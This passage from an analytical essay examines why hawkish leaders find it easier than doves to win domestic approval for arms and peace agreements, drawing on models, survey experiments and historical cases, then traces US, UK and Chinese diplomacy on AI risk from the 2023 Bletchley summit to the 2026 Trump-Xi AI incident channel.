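In the same example, suppose the endorser is as hawkish as the president with a g of 0.9 but belongs to the opposition, and defeating the president would be worth 0.12 to her. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.10 to her, so 0.02 is enough to win her over. If the rival will cheat, she loses 0.05 from the treaty and needs 0.17. Colleagues who see her accept 0.02 can conclude that the treaty is safe. A dovish president would give her 0.02 for a safe treaty, which is worth 0.10 to him, but not 0.17 for an unsafe one, which is worth only 0.017 to him.

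This also explains why a president bargains with the expert rather than the wavering senators. The senators can't tell a safe treaty from an unsafe one, so to convince them his is safe, he would have to offer them more than any president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to offer. The expert already knows whether the treaty is safe, so he only has to offer her enough to support a safe one.

Kreps and colleagues explain that presidents usually pay for endorsements with defence spending because a favour on another subject would look improper and make it harder for the endorser to argue that the whole package was safe. They prove in a supplement that a dove who pays for an endorsement does best to propose the arms cuts that someone with views halfway between his and the endorser's would choose. The more dovish he is, the deeper the cuts and the larger the payment. Carter and Obama faced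 this ratification premium over SALT II and New START.

Real bargaining differs from the model in several ways. Senators can learn from the concessions a president makes to an endorser only if they can see them, and presidents often settle with the military chiefs in private before a treaty reaches the Senate. An endorser can also ask for more after the president has signed. In the model, an endorser who accepts concessions then supports the treaty, but Senator Jon Kyl kept his concessions and voted against New START.

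The model also leaves out the rival's reaction. If a president wins approval for cutting one weapon by building more of another, the rival might decide that the bargain is no longer worth keeping. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered. This is reassuring, but it covers only two treaties with one country, and another rival might object.

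Kreps and colleagues also warn that the model fits arms control better than trade. Few interest groups lobby over missiles, but many companies lobby over trade and give Congress their own information. This leaves the president with less of an information advantage and more people to compensate. An agreement on AI would probably be closer to trade in this respect, because private companies build the most advanced systems and often understand them better than officials do. A senator looking for expert advice might therefore turn to a company that would lose business under the agreement.

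### Testing the hawk's advantage on voters

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of a leader's reputation from the effect of a rival's behaviour. Mattes and Weeks (2019) report a series of such experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one of them in a summary for general readers. They ran it in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans.

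Each participant read about an imaginary president in 2027, when tension with China in the Arctic was high. The researchers chose at random whether to describe him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the participants then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had changed nothing. Participants said whether they approved of how he was doing his job. They then read that China had responded either with friendship or by taking advantage of the United States, and said again whether they approved.

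Compared with leaving policy unchanged, conciliation raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. A failed gesture made both leaders less popular, but it hurt the dove more. When the gesture succeeded, participants still thought less of the dove for making it, while the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing.

As the theory predicts, participants were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made the gesture as a moderate. Voters may also favour hawks because they associate hawkish views with strong leadership, a link other researchers found in American election surveys and an experiment of their own. A hawk may therefore have some extra goodwill before he makes any gesture.

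The advantage in the Arctic experiment is too large to be an accident of sampling, but its exact size is uncertain. Comparing hawks and doves with and without the gesture divides the 1,200 participants into four groups of about 300. By a rough calculation, the 23-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction.

A bigger problem is that the president in the experiment made a concession and got nothing in return. In most of the historical agreements, the rival accepted limits too, as Moscow did in the 1987 missile treaty. Voters might punish a dove much less for that kind of exchange. The experiment is a better guide to how they would treat a leader who made the first concession.

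The experiment also made everyone pay attention. Participants had just read about the gesture and knew little else about the leader, whereas voters can also judge a real president on prices, jobs and other issues. Few Americans had heard much about New START when the Senate voted on it. The 23 points are therefore a rough guide to what could happen if opponents made an agreement famous, but not to how many votes a dove would lose in an ordinary year.

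### Labels that don't wear off

Because the imaginary president's party and reputation were assigned at random, there were as many hawkish Democrats as hawkish Republicans. Real voters seldom encounter them in equal numbers. In March 2026, YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) asked 556 American adults to place themselves between hawk and dove. Among Democrats, 67 percent leaned towards dove and 6 percent towards hawk. Among Republicans, 44 percent leaned towards hawk and 9 percent towards dove. Respondents were rating themselves, not politicians, but the results suggest that a Democratic president would have to work hard to be seen as a hawk.

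Kreps and colleagues think voters don't notice that hawks can make peace easily while doves have to buy more weapons to do it, because voters see the treaty and miss the side payments. On this account, the parties keep reputations that don't match how they behave. A Democrat who signs an arms agreement looks like a dove, even if he spent so much to get it approved that total military effort ends up higher than under a more moderate president. His reputation then makes the next agreement expensive too.

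Scholars disagreed in 2018 about whether Donald Trump could use the hawk's advantage in talks with North Korea. Mattes and Weeks thought he probably could, since he had threatened the country with "fire and fury" only months earlier. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz were sceptical. A 2026 survey of more than 8,500 American adults, reported by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, suggests that toughness alone doesn't secure trust. Confidence in Trump's decisions about China had fallen six points in a year, to 39 percent.

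Americans' views of China have also changed since Mattes and Weeks ran their experiment. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China, up from 40 percent in 2024. Democrats accounted for much of the change, with 66 percent in favour, while Republicans still preferred to limit China's rise. If Mattes and Weeks repeated their experiment now, a conciliatory Democrat might lose less support among his own voters. He would probably lose as much as before among Republicans, and a treaty needs the votes of senators whom those Republicans elect.

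### How a hawk looks from the other side

A leader who makes peace has to convince the rival as well as his own country, and the reputation that helps him at home can hurt him abroad. In the spring of 2021 Mattes and Weeks reversed the roles in their experiment. They told more than 4,500 American adults that a Russian leader had closed a military base in the Arctic and hoped to find common ground, and asked whether the United States should reduce its own bases there. Some participants read that he was known for favouring military solutions, and others that he was known for favouring diplomacy.

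In the version where the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, about 30 percent of participants wanted to respond in kind to the hawk, and the share was 16 percentage points higher for the dove. When Russia was stronger, only about 17 percent wanted to respond in kind to the hawk, and barely more did for the dove. In both versions, participants were 31 points more likely to think that the dove really wanted peace than that the hawk did. Closing nearly all the Russian bases instead of one didn't reliably narrow the gap between the hawk and the dove.

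Mao Zedong told Nixon in 1972 that he "preferred rightists", because they could do what the left only talked about. Goldfien's theory explains when foreign governments prefer to deal with a hawk. To end a rivalry, a leader needs the will to make peace, which doves have more of, and the ability to get it accepted at home, which hawks have more of. Elections make that ability more important, so foreign governments prefer hawks in democracies. In dictatorships they prefer doves, who are keener to reach agreement.

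Goldfien tests this on Reagan and Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who agreed to the Camp David accords in 1978 and a peace treaty the next year. Because Begin was a hardliner, his willingness to return the Sinai peninsula persuaded many Israelis that there was no better choice. Just before parliament voted on the accords, 75 percent of the public supported them. Sadat had earlier complained that Israel lacked a leader who could guide its public, and Begin's reputation encouraged him to negotiate. Sadat kept negotiating despite student protests, which his police broke up, and the resignations of several foreign ministers and senior aides.

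The pattern is interesting because it appears in two quite different cases. Unlike the superpowers, Egypt and Israel were neighbours with a territorial dispute. But both cases ended in agreement, and both paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove, so they can't show that other pairings do worse. Goldfien acknowledges this limit and suggests comparing all the world's rivalries.

Sadat also fits the theory less easily than Goldfien suggests. He had launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973, and Egypt's early successes in that war probably gave him some of the standing at home that hawks enjoy. Islamist soldiers assassinated him in October 1981, partly because of the peace with Israel. He had no election to fear, but he suffered worse consequences at home than any elected leader in this history. Egypt kept the treaty after his death.

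Goldfien concludes that a dovish leader in Beijing or Moscow could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West. By his reasoning, a Chinese leader's wish for an agreement would matter more than Chinese public opinion. Foreigners have few ways to observe that wish, especially when the leader controls what officials say and newspapers print.

### Leaders who never try

All the historical evidence comes from leaders who decided to negotiate. Leaders who stayed away because they expected punishment left no treaty, vote or poll to study. This can hide the hawks' advantage. Suppose ten hawks and ten doves each have a chance to reach an agreement. Eight hawks try and six succeed. Only four doves try, choosing the safest moments, and three succeed. Both groups succeed in three-quarters of their attempts, so comparing their success rates would show no difference, even though the hawks reached twice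 as many agreements.

There is some evidence that doves wait for favorable political conditions. Goldfien cites research by James Kim suggesting that dovish presidents pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls. In 2009 Obama promised to seek approval for the nuclear test ban that the Senate had rejected ten years earlier, but he never asked for a vote, so a count of treaties won and lost would leave out his decision.

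Hawks also avoid negotiating, usually because they don't want an agreement. In the model, a strong hawk refuses terms that senators would gladly have approved. A hawk's advantage in getting a treaty approved therefore doesn't show how often he will seek one. A country that elected only hawks might sign very few treaties, even if its legislature approved every one it received.

Officials may also drop ideas before a leader hears of them. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about their views of China. They found varied opinions, contrary to fears of a rigid consensus. But many participants complained of "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of survey respondents mentioned professional pressure. People who feel such pressure may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and the findings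 don't show how many proposals the pressure stopped. Still, if cautious officials remove the most conciliatory options early, a president will seem to face less opposition than he would if he proposed those options.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who makes the gesture, which is the main reason to take the 2017 result seriously despite its artificial setting. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that doves lose more support at home than hawks for the same act, and that the list of treaties probably understates the difference.

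### Whether the costs do any good

Some people defend the political obstacles that leaders face at home, and the model by Kreps and colleagues partly supports them. In the model, a dovish leader would sometimes sign a treaty that the rival intended to break. Senators prevent this by requiring an expert's endorsement, and they judge which treaties to approve by what the endorser demands in return. Opposition can also improve a treaty that is basically sound, as when senators found flaws in Reagan's missile treaty.

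This works only while what an endorser demands for her support depends mainly on the treaty's safety. If the parties grow more hostile and the president's defeat becomes worth 0.25 to the endorser instead of 0.12, she will demand 0.15 to support even a safe treaty. The treaty is worth only 0.10 to him, so he will refuse. She would have judged the same treaty good for the country if a president of her own party had signed it. Such hostility blocks safe and unsafe agreements alike, so colleagues learn nothing about the treaty from her refusal.

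Senate scrutiny is also lopsided, because hawkish critics look for agreements that give away too much and have little reason to stop one that achieves too little. The Senate approved Bush's Moscow Treaty unanimously despite its weakness, but made Obama fight for New START, even though that treaty had its own inspections. A president who has to agree to new weapons to win approval may also end up with a safe treaty that restrains very little.

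A second defence is that opposition at home helps a leader win better terms abroad. Joe Clare argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014) that doves have more bargaining power when their domestic opponents are hawks. A rival would rather face the dove again than a hawk who might take over, so it concedes more to keep the dove in office. Yet a rival can just as reasonably hold back from making deals with a leader who may not last, as George Bush did with Gorbachev in 1989.

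Losing support at home might also make a leader's promise more believable, because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to risk his career for it. The 2021 experiments support this only indirectly, because the Russian leader in them gave up military strength rather than support at home. When he closed most of his Arctic bases instead of one, the share of Americans willing to respond in kind rose from 37 to 45 percent where the United States was already stronger, and from 18 to 44 percent where it was weaker. But closing more bases also left the United States in a stronger military position, which gave Americans a reason to respond in kind whether or not they thought he was sincere.

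When leaders take political risks at home to make a deal, a rival state can see that they are probably sincere, but also that their opponents may later undo the deal. Obama's fight with Congress in 2015 gave Iran's leaders good evidence that he meant to keep his side of the nuclear deal. It also showed them that most senators opposed the deal, and his successor withdrew from it less than three years later.

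## 2023 and 2024: Sunak, Biden and the first AI talks with China

In September 2023 the British government invited China to the AI Safety Summit, a conference on the dangers of AI that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was to host at Bletchley Park that November. Days earlier, newspapers had revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Sunak would only call China an "epoch-defining challenge", but HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted the government to formally classify it as a "threat".

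Sunak had earlier said the summit would be open to "like-minded" countries. When reporters asked whether China was one, his spokesman called it an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and said Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while shutting out a country so advanced in the technology (Hughes 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*).

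### Truss's letter

In late October Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation, which she said had left her "deeply disturbed". She argued that China had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as a means of state control (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). Ministers had already decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and she thought the concerns behind that decision should have kept China away from Bletchley. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

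Not all Conservative hawks opposed the invitation. Bob Seely, an MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, called it "broadly good news", though he saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way. Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leaving China out of the discussion would have done nothing to slow its development of AI.

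Truss reasonably doubted that China would keep its promises, but the summit involved hardly any that it could break. Her security argument was stronger, because governments and companies were going to discuss how to test the most advanced models. Sunak addressed it by keeping Chinese officials out of those discussions.

### What China signed

Nobody in London was sure that China would attend the summit. The United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China two weeks earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of pulling out. In the end Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

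China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or by design, and agreed to keep working together to understand the risks. The declaration set no limits on AI and created no inspections or legal duties. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that people who had wanted to exclude China were wrong, and so were those who had thought it would never sign.

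Sunak's government did not invite Chinese officials to the second day of the summit, when a smaller group of governments agreed with AI companies to test new models before their release. That agreement was the summit's main practical result. Criticism from his own party may have encouraged Sunak to limit the invitation, but he had good reason to do so anyway, since companies were unlikely to show governments their unreleased models if Chinese officials were present.

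There is little sign that the invitation to China did Sunak lasting political damage. The declaration needed no vote in Parliament, and no minister resigned over the invitation. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that Sunak had survived the controversy and that voters were unlikely to notice the summit. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election heavily, but they had been far behind in the polls before the invitation. South Korea and France, which hosted the next two summits, also invited China.

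### The agreement at Woodside

Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, and they agreed to start government talks on AI. In its one sentence on the subject, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reported that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through such talks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and found the Chinese statement even vaguer. Neither government gave details of what the talks would cover.

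Some people had expected more. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that experts said an agreement might include a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear systems. Before the meeting, there were also rumours of a ban covering nuclear warheads and drones. Biden announced the AI talks third, after renewed contacts between the two militaries and cooperation against fentanyl.

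Republicans attacked the meeting on several grounds, but few of them mentioned AI. The day before, 22 Republican senators, including Roger Wicker, issued a joint statement through Wicker's office that did not refer to AI. They wanted China to release detained Americans and act on fentanyl, and they warned Biden not to "give an inch" on Taiwan. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the meeting "fruitless" in *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023) and said it made the United States look "incredibly weak". In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on Biden-Xi Meeting*, Senator Jim Risch criticized Biden's diplomacy with Xi, saying the president was "caving" in return for "meaningless working groups".

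The presidential campaign had already begun. According to The Daily Wire's *Trump Says Chinese President Will See A 'Feeble And Compromised Politician'*, Donald Trump told a rally in New Hampshire that Xi could exploit Biden's weakness. In *Biden And Xi* (2023), the Republican National Committee accused Biden of spending his whole career "kowtowing to the Chinese Communist Party". Nikki Haley, another candidate, called the meeting embarrassing.

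Biden would have faced most of this criticism whatever the two presidents discussed, so adding AI to the agenda did him little political harm. However, the Washington Times (2023) found critics of the AI talks themselves, who said that China could not be trusted to keep any resulting deal.

Biden presented the talks as part of managing competition with China so that it did not turn into conflict. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Takeaways from the Biden-Xi summit, where low expectations were met*, he needed the summit to succeed because a crisis with China in an election year would have helped Republicans argue that the world was slipping out of his control, but he also had to look tough. On the evening of the summit, he told a reporter that he still considered Xi a dictator.

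### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In the days beforehand, American officials lowered expectations by telling reporters that they were not seeking any particular result and would not discuss joint research on advanced AI (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one said, referring mainly to the controls on chips.

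About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, who included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. His colleagues came from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

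The two governments issued separate statements and announced neither an agreement nor a date for another meeting. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China). The Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure" and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI, according to the translated statement in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, pointed out that UN leadership could sideline the United States.

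Congress was meanwhile moving towards tighter restrictions. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2024) reported that, with support from both parties, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that month to help the president control exports of AI models. In June House Republicans attacked a long-standing agreement on scientific cooperation with China. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in *Moolenaar, Colleagues Demand Admin Show Congress the Data on Tech Transfer* (2024) that Beijing had used the agreement to advance its military aims.

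### The statement in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

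MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. A reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, what had changed since China refused weeks earlier to join an international statement in Seoul on the same subject. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan replied. "We had this agreement today."

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan presented the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as a basic principle to build on. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

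The commitment required no change in US policy, because the United States had already adopted the same rule on its own in 2022. It was also narrow, since a human could still make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system. Neither side offered a way to check whether the other was complying. But China had long resisted talks about its nuclear forces, so even a one-sentence commitment was useful if China could not easily disown it.

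### What kept the agenda narrow

Most of the difficulty in Geneva came from the dispute over chips. Four people who attended said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control, as academic and almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains the failure in a similar way, saying the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the Chinese delegation, since officials from China's science and industry ministries also attended, although the foreign ministry was in charge.

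The two governments may have disagreed about the risks less than this suggests. Six months earlier China had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm, and The Japan Times reported that both delegations in Geneva stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. Chinese negotiators also had a tactical reason to seem unworried, because showing that they wanted an agreement on runaway AI for its own sake would have made it harder to ask for chips in return.

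Fear of attack at home is the hardest of the three causes to measure, because Biden's officials agreed with his critics about chips. His administration had introduced the chip controls in 2022 and tightened them a year later. When officials said before the Geneva talks that the controls were not up for negotiation, they were stating their own policy as well as protecting themselves from Republicans.

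The Lima meeting is a rough test of whether Biden defended the controls out of conviction or fear of voters. The election was over, and he would never face voters again. Xi complained about the controls in his opening remarks, but Biden still defended them, and Sullivan said the administration would urge Trump's team to keep them. This suggests conviction more than fear, although a president with two months left could hardly have negotiated a larger bargain even if he had wanted one.

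Domestic politics probably mattered more for a deal that Biden never attempted, easing US chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter controls, so Democrats too would have accused him of appeasement. Keeping the controls gave Biden an answer to anyone who called him soft on China, but it also meant that his negotiators arrived in Geneva with nothing to offer that the Chinese wanted.

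There is no sign that the AI talks lost any votes for Biden or for Kamala Harris, the vice president who replaced him as the Democratic candidate. Like Sunak, Biden had agreed to so little that opponents had no concession to campaign against.

### The end of the Geneva channel

On the day of the Woodside meeting, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, warned that nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents". He and Representative Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human control over American nuclear launches, which would have bound Trump but not Xi. Four House Republicans supported their bill.

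In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said. All of Biden and Xi's commitments on AI were non-binding, so Trump could drop them without announcing anything.

The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump took office in January 2025. It had met only once, and no law or treaty required another meeting. A White House official and an acting State Department envoy had led the American side, and new presidents usually fill such posts with their own people. Regular meetings between ministers had probably helped the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking survive its first change of president.

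Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts continued. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at a Davos session for the official dialogue to resume, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. China announced a new dialogue that May, after Trump visited Beijing.

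## 2025 and 2026: Trump, Xi and the AI dialogue

Official talks on AI resumed as a by-product of trade talks. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after months in which their countries had raised tariffs on each other's goods and China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the meeting called the result "a massive victory" and listed Chinese commitments on fentanyl, rare earths and American chip companies. AI was a minor topic, listed in the Chinese account as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation.

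In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Biden's officials had refused to discuss chips at the 2024 talks in Geneva. Trump gave China part of what it had wanted there and asked for no commitment on AI safety in return.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to go since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but officials took four months to begin it.

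The talks began in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first session of the AI dialogue and said it took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

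Putting economic officials in charge had advantages. The Wolf Amendment restricts what the White House science office can do with China but does not cover the Treasury. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts also met often, whereas the diplomats who went to Geneva met once. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could end too. The trade truce that the two leaders extended in September runs only until 10 January 2027.

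### What the two governments wrote

The White House published the results of the state visit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list within a day. The wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the American text, and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

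| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

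According to the White House, the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list has no such item, and Chinese officials still call it AI. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but his administration uses it for AI in general, so for now the two texts probably mean the same thing. A later administration that returned to the researchers' meaning could claim that the channel was only ever for incidents involving systems far more capable than people.

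Neither government defined "incident". It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent's proposal in New York had covered incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but neither published text contains that limit.

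A Chinese company might find that criminals have been using its model to break into American hospital networks. The two texts do not settle whether this would be an AI incident or an ordinary crime, or whether Beijing should warn Washington before catching anyone. They do not mention companies, although a company would usually be the first to know.

Some people compared the channel to the 1963 hotline. The hotline agreement did not define a crisis either, but it worked well enough because a leader who wanted to talk could send a message. An alert system needs clearer terms because it depends on each government disclosing problems at its own companies or laboratories. If the governments have not agreed on what they must report, either one can stay silent without violating the agreement.

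Even so, the two governments had a practical reason to start small. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said analysts valued the working groups it set up because they might keep disputes from escalating. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries would also complete a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

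### Who attacked what

Most of the criticism in Congress came before the two governments had published anything, and little of it concerned AI. ABC News observed that lawmakers had long seen little risk in sounding tough on China. The war with Iran had made them angrier at China, because American officials accused it of giving components and intelligence to Iran's military.

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected mainly to the welcome. He suggested that during the meal Trump might ask Xi about Taiwan and the Chinese navy's harassment of Filipino fishermen. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a video tracing Xi's career since 1974, and at the end called him "the biggest opponent of freedom and liberty in the world".

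Senator Mitch McConnell and three other Republicans were more concerned about what Trump might already have conceded. After the Beijing summit, his administration had paused a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, the largest ever, and Trump had called such sales a "very good negotiating chip". The senators wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging him to go ahead with aid and sales. They asked how the United States could deter China if "the price of keeping up diplomatic appearances" was denying weapons to its partners.

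Democrats worried about a different concession. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, held a press conference with three colleagues to warn against weakening export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. They feared that such exports could erase the American lead in AI.

Other senators wanted Trump to negotiate more on AI than he planned to. On 23 September Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues called for a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for the most advanced models. The text appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They asked him to cover:

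- standards for developing and testing models;
- oversight and monitoring of models;
- human control over autonomous systems;
- technical means of verifying that each side was keeping to whatever they agreed.

Trump and Xi's agreement two days later included none of this. Much like the nuclear freeze movement under Reagan, the senators had criticised a Republican president for negotiating too little.

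No prominent member of Congress seems to have opposed the incident channel itself. Even Wicker had said he hoped for progress on AI. Sharper words came from within the administration, where Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. But in the same post he said that the United States was committed to dialogue, so he was stating its limits and reassuring people who might otherwise have objected.

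The quarrels over other subjects could still damage the AI talks. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. If McConnell and his colleagues persuade Trump to release the $14 billion package, Beijing may suspend the AI dialogue too, although none of them has asked for the dialogue to stop.

### A president who plays down the danger

Trump is an unlikely founder of an AI safety channel. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity and has said that beating China matters most in AI. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

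Sputnik's Chinese-language *White House: Chinese and US leaders agree to say "super intelligence"* (2026) carried the Chinese account of the same meeting. In that account, Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Chinese officials had a motive to pick out his warmest remarks. But the two positions can be reconciled. A president who wants American companies to move as fast as possible can still accept a channel for incidents as a precaution, because it does not slow anyone down.

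Not all Republicans shared Trump's views on regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from his budget bill, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, joined Cantwell in proposing its removal. That September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government test the most advanced models before companies could release them. Both proposals concerned American law, and a senator who wants to regulate American companies may still not trust China. But they show that a Republican could take the dangers of AI seriously without breaking with the party on much else.

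Meanwhile, relations between the two countries' AI industries were getting worse. In the month of the state visit, American security agencies accused several Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own systems on those models' answers. This made it easy for opponents of the talks to argue that a government that tolerated such copying might also exploit anything it learned in a safety dialogue.

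### Voters and the midterm elections

The Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions losses for Trump's Republicans, particularly in farming states.

The AI agreement is very unlikely to have contributed to the losses. The White House announced it late on a Friday night, less than six weeks before the vote. It cost no money, needed no approval from Congress and gave China nothing that opponents could easily show in an advertisement. The Korea Times called high energy prices a crucial issue for voters, and even at the September summit Trump had urged Xi to produce more refined fuel. A consultant told Ng that a farm deal with China could help Trump after the losses, and that agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips.

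The Chicago Council's survey of views on China suggests that public opinion in 2026 gave Trump some room for talks. But general questions about China are a poor guide to opinion on AI. People who tell a pollster they favour cooperation may want cheaper goods and fewer tariffs, yet object to showing Chinese officials how American companies test their models. Others may want a hotline with China's government because they dislike and distrust it.

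### How Beijing presented the agreement

Xi faced no election, and his critics had little opportunity to speak. In October 2025, two weeks before he met Trump in Busan, the Communist Party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. Any generals who disliked the idea of telling the United States about accidents with Chinese AI had good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what the generals think, and generals who keep quiet may still not pass on the information the channel needs.

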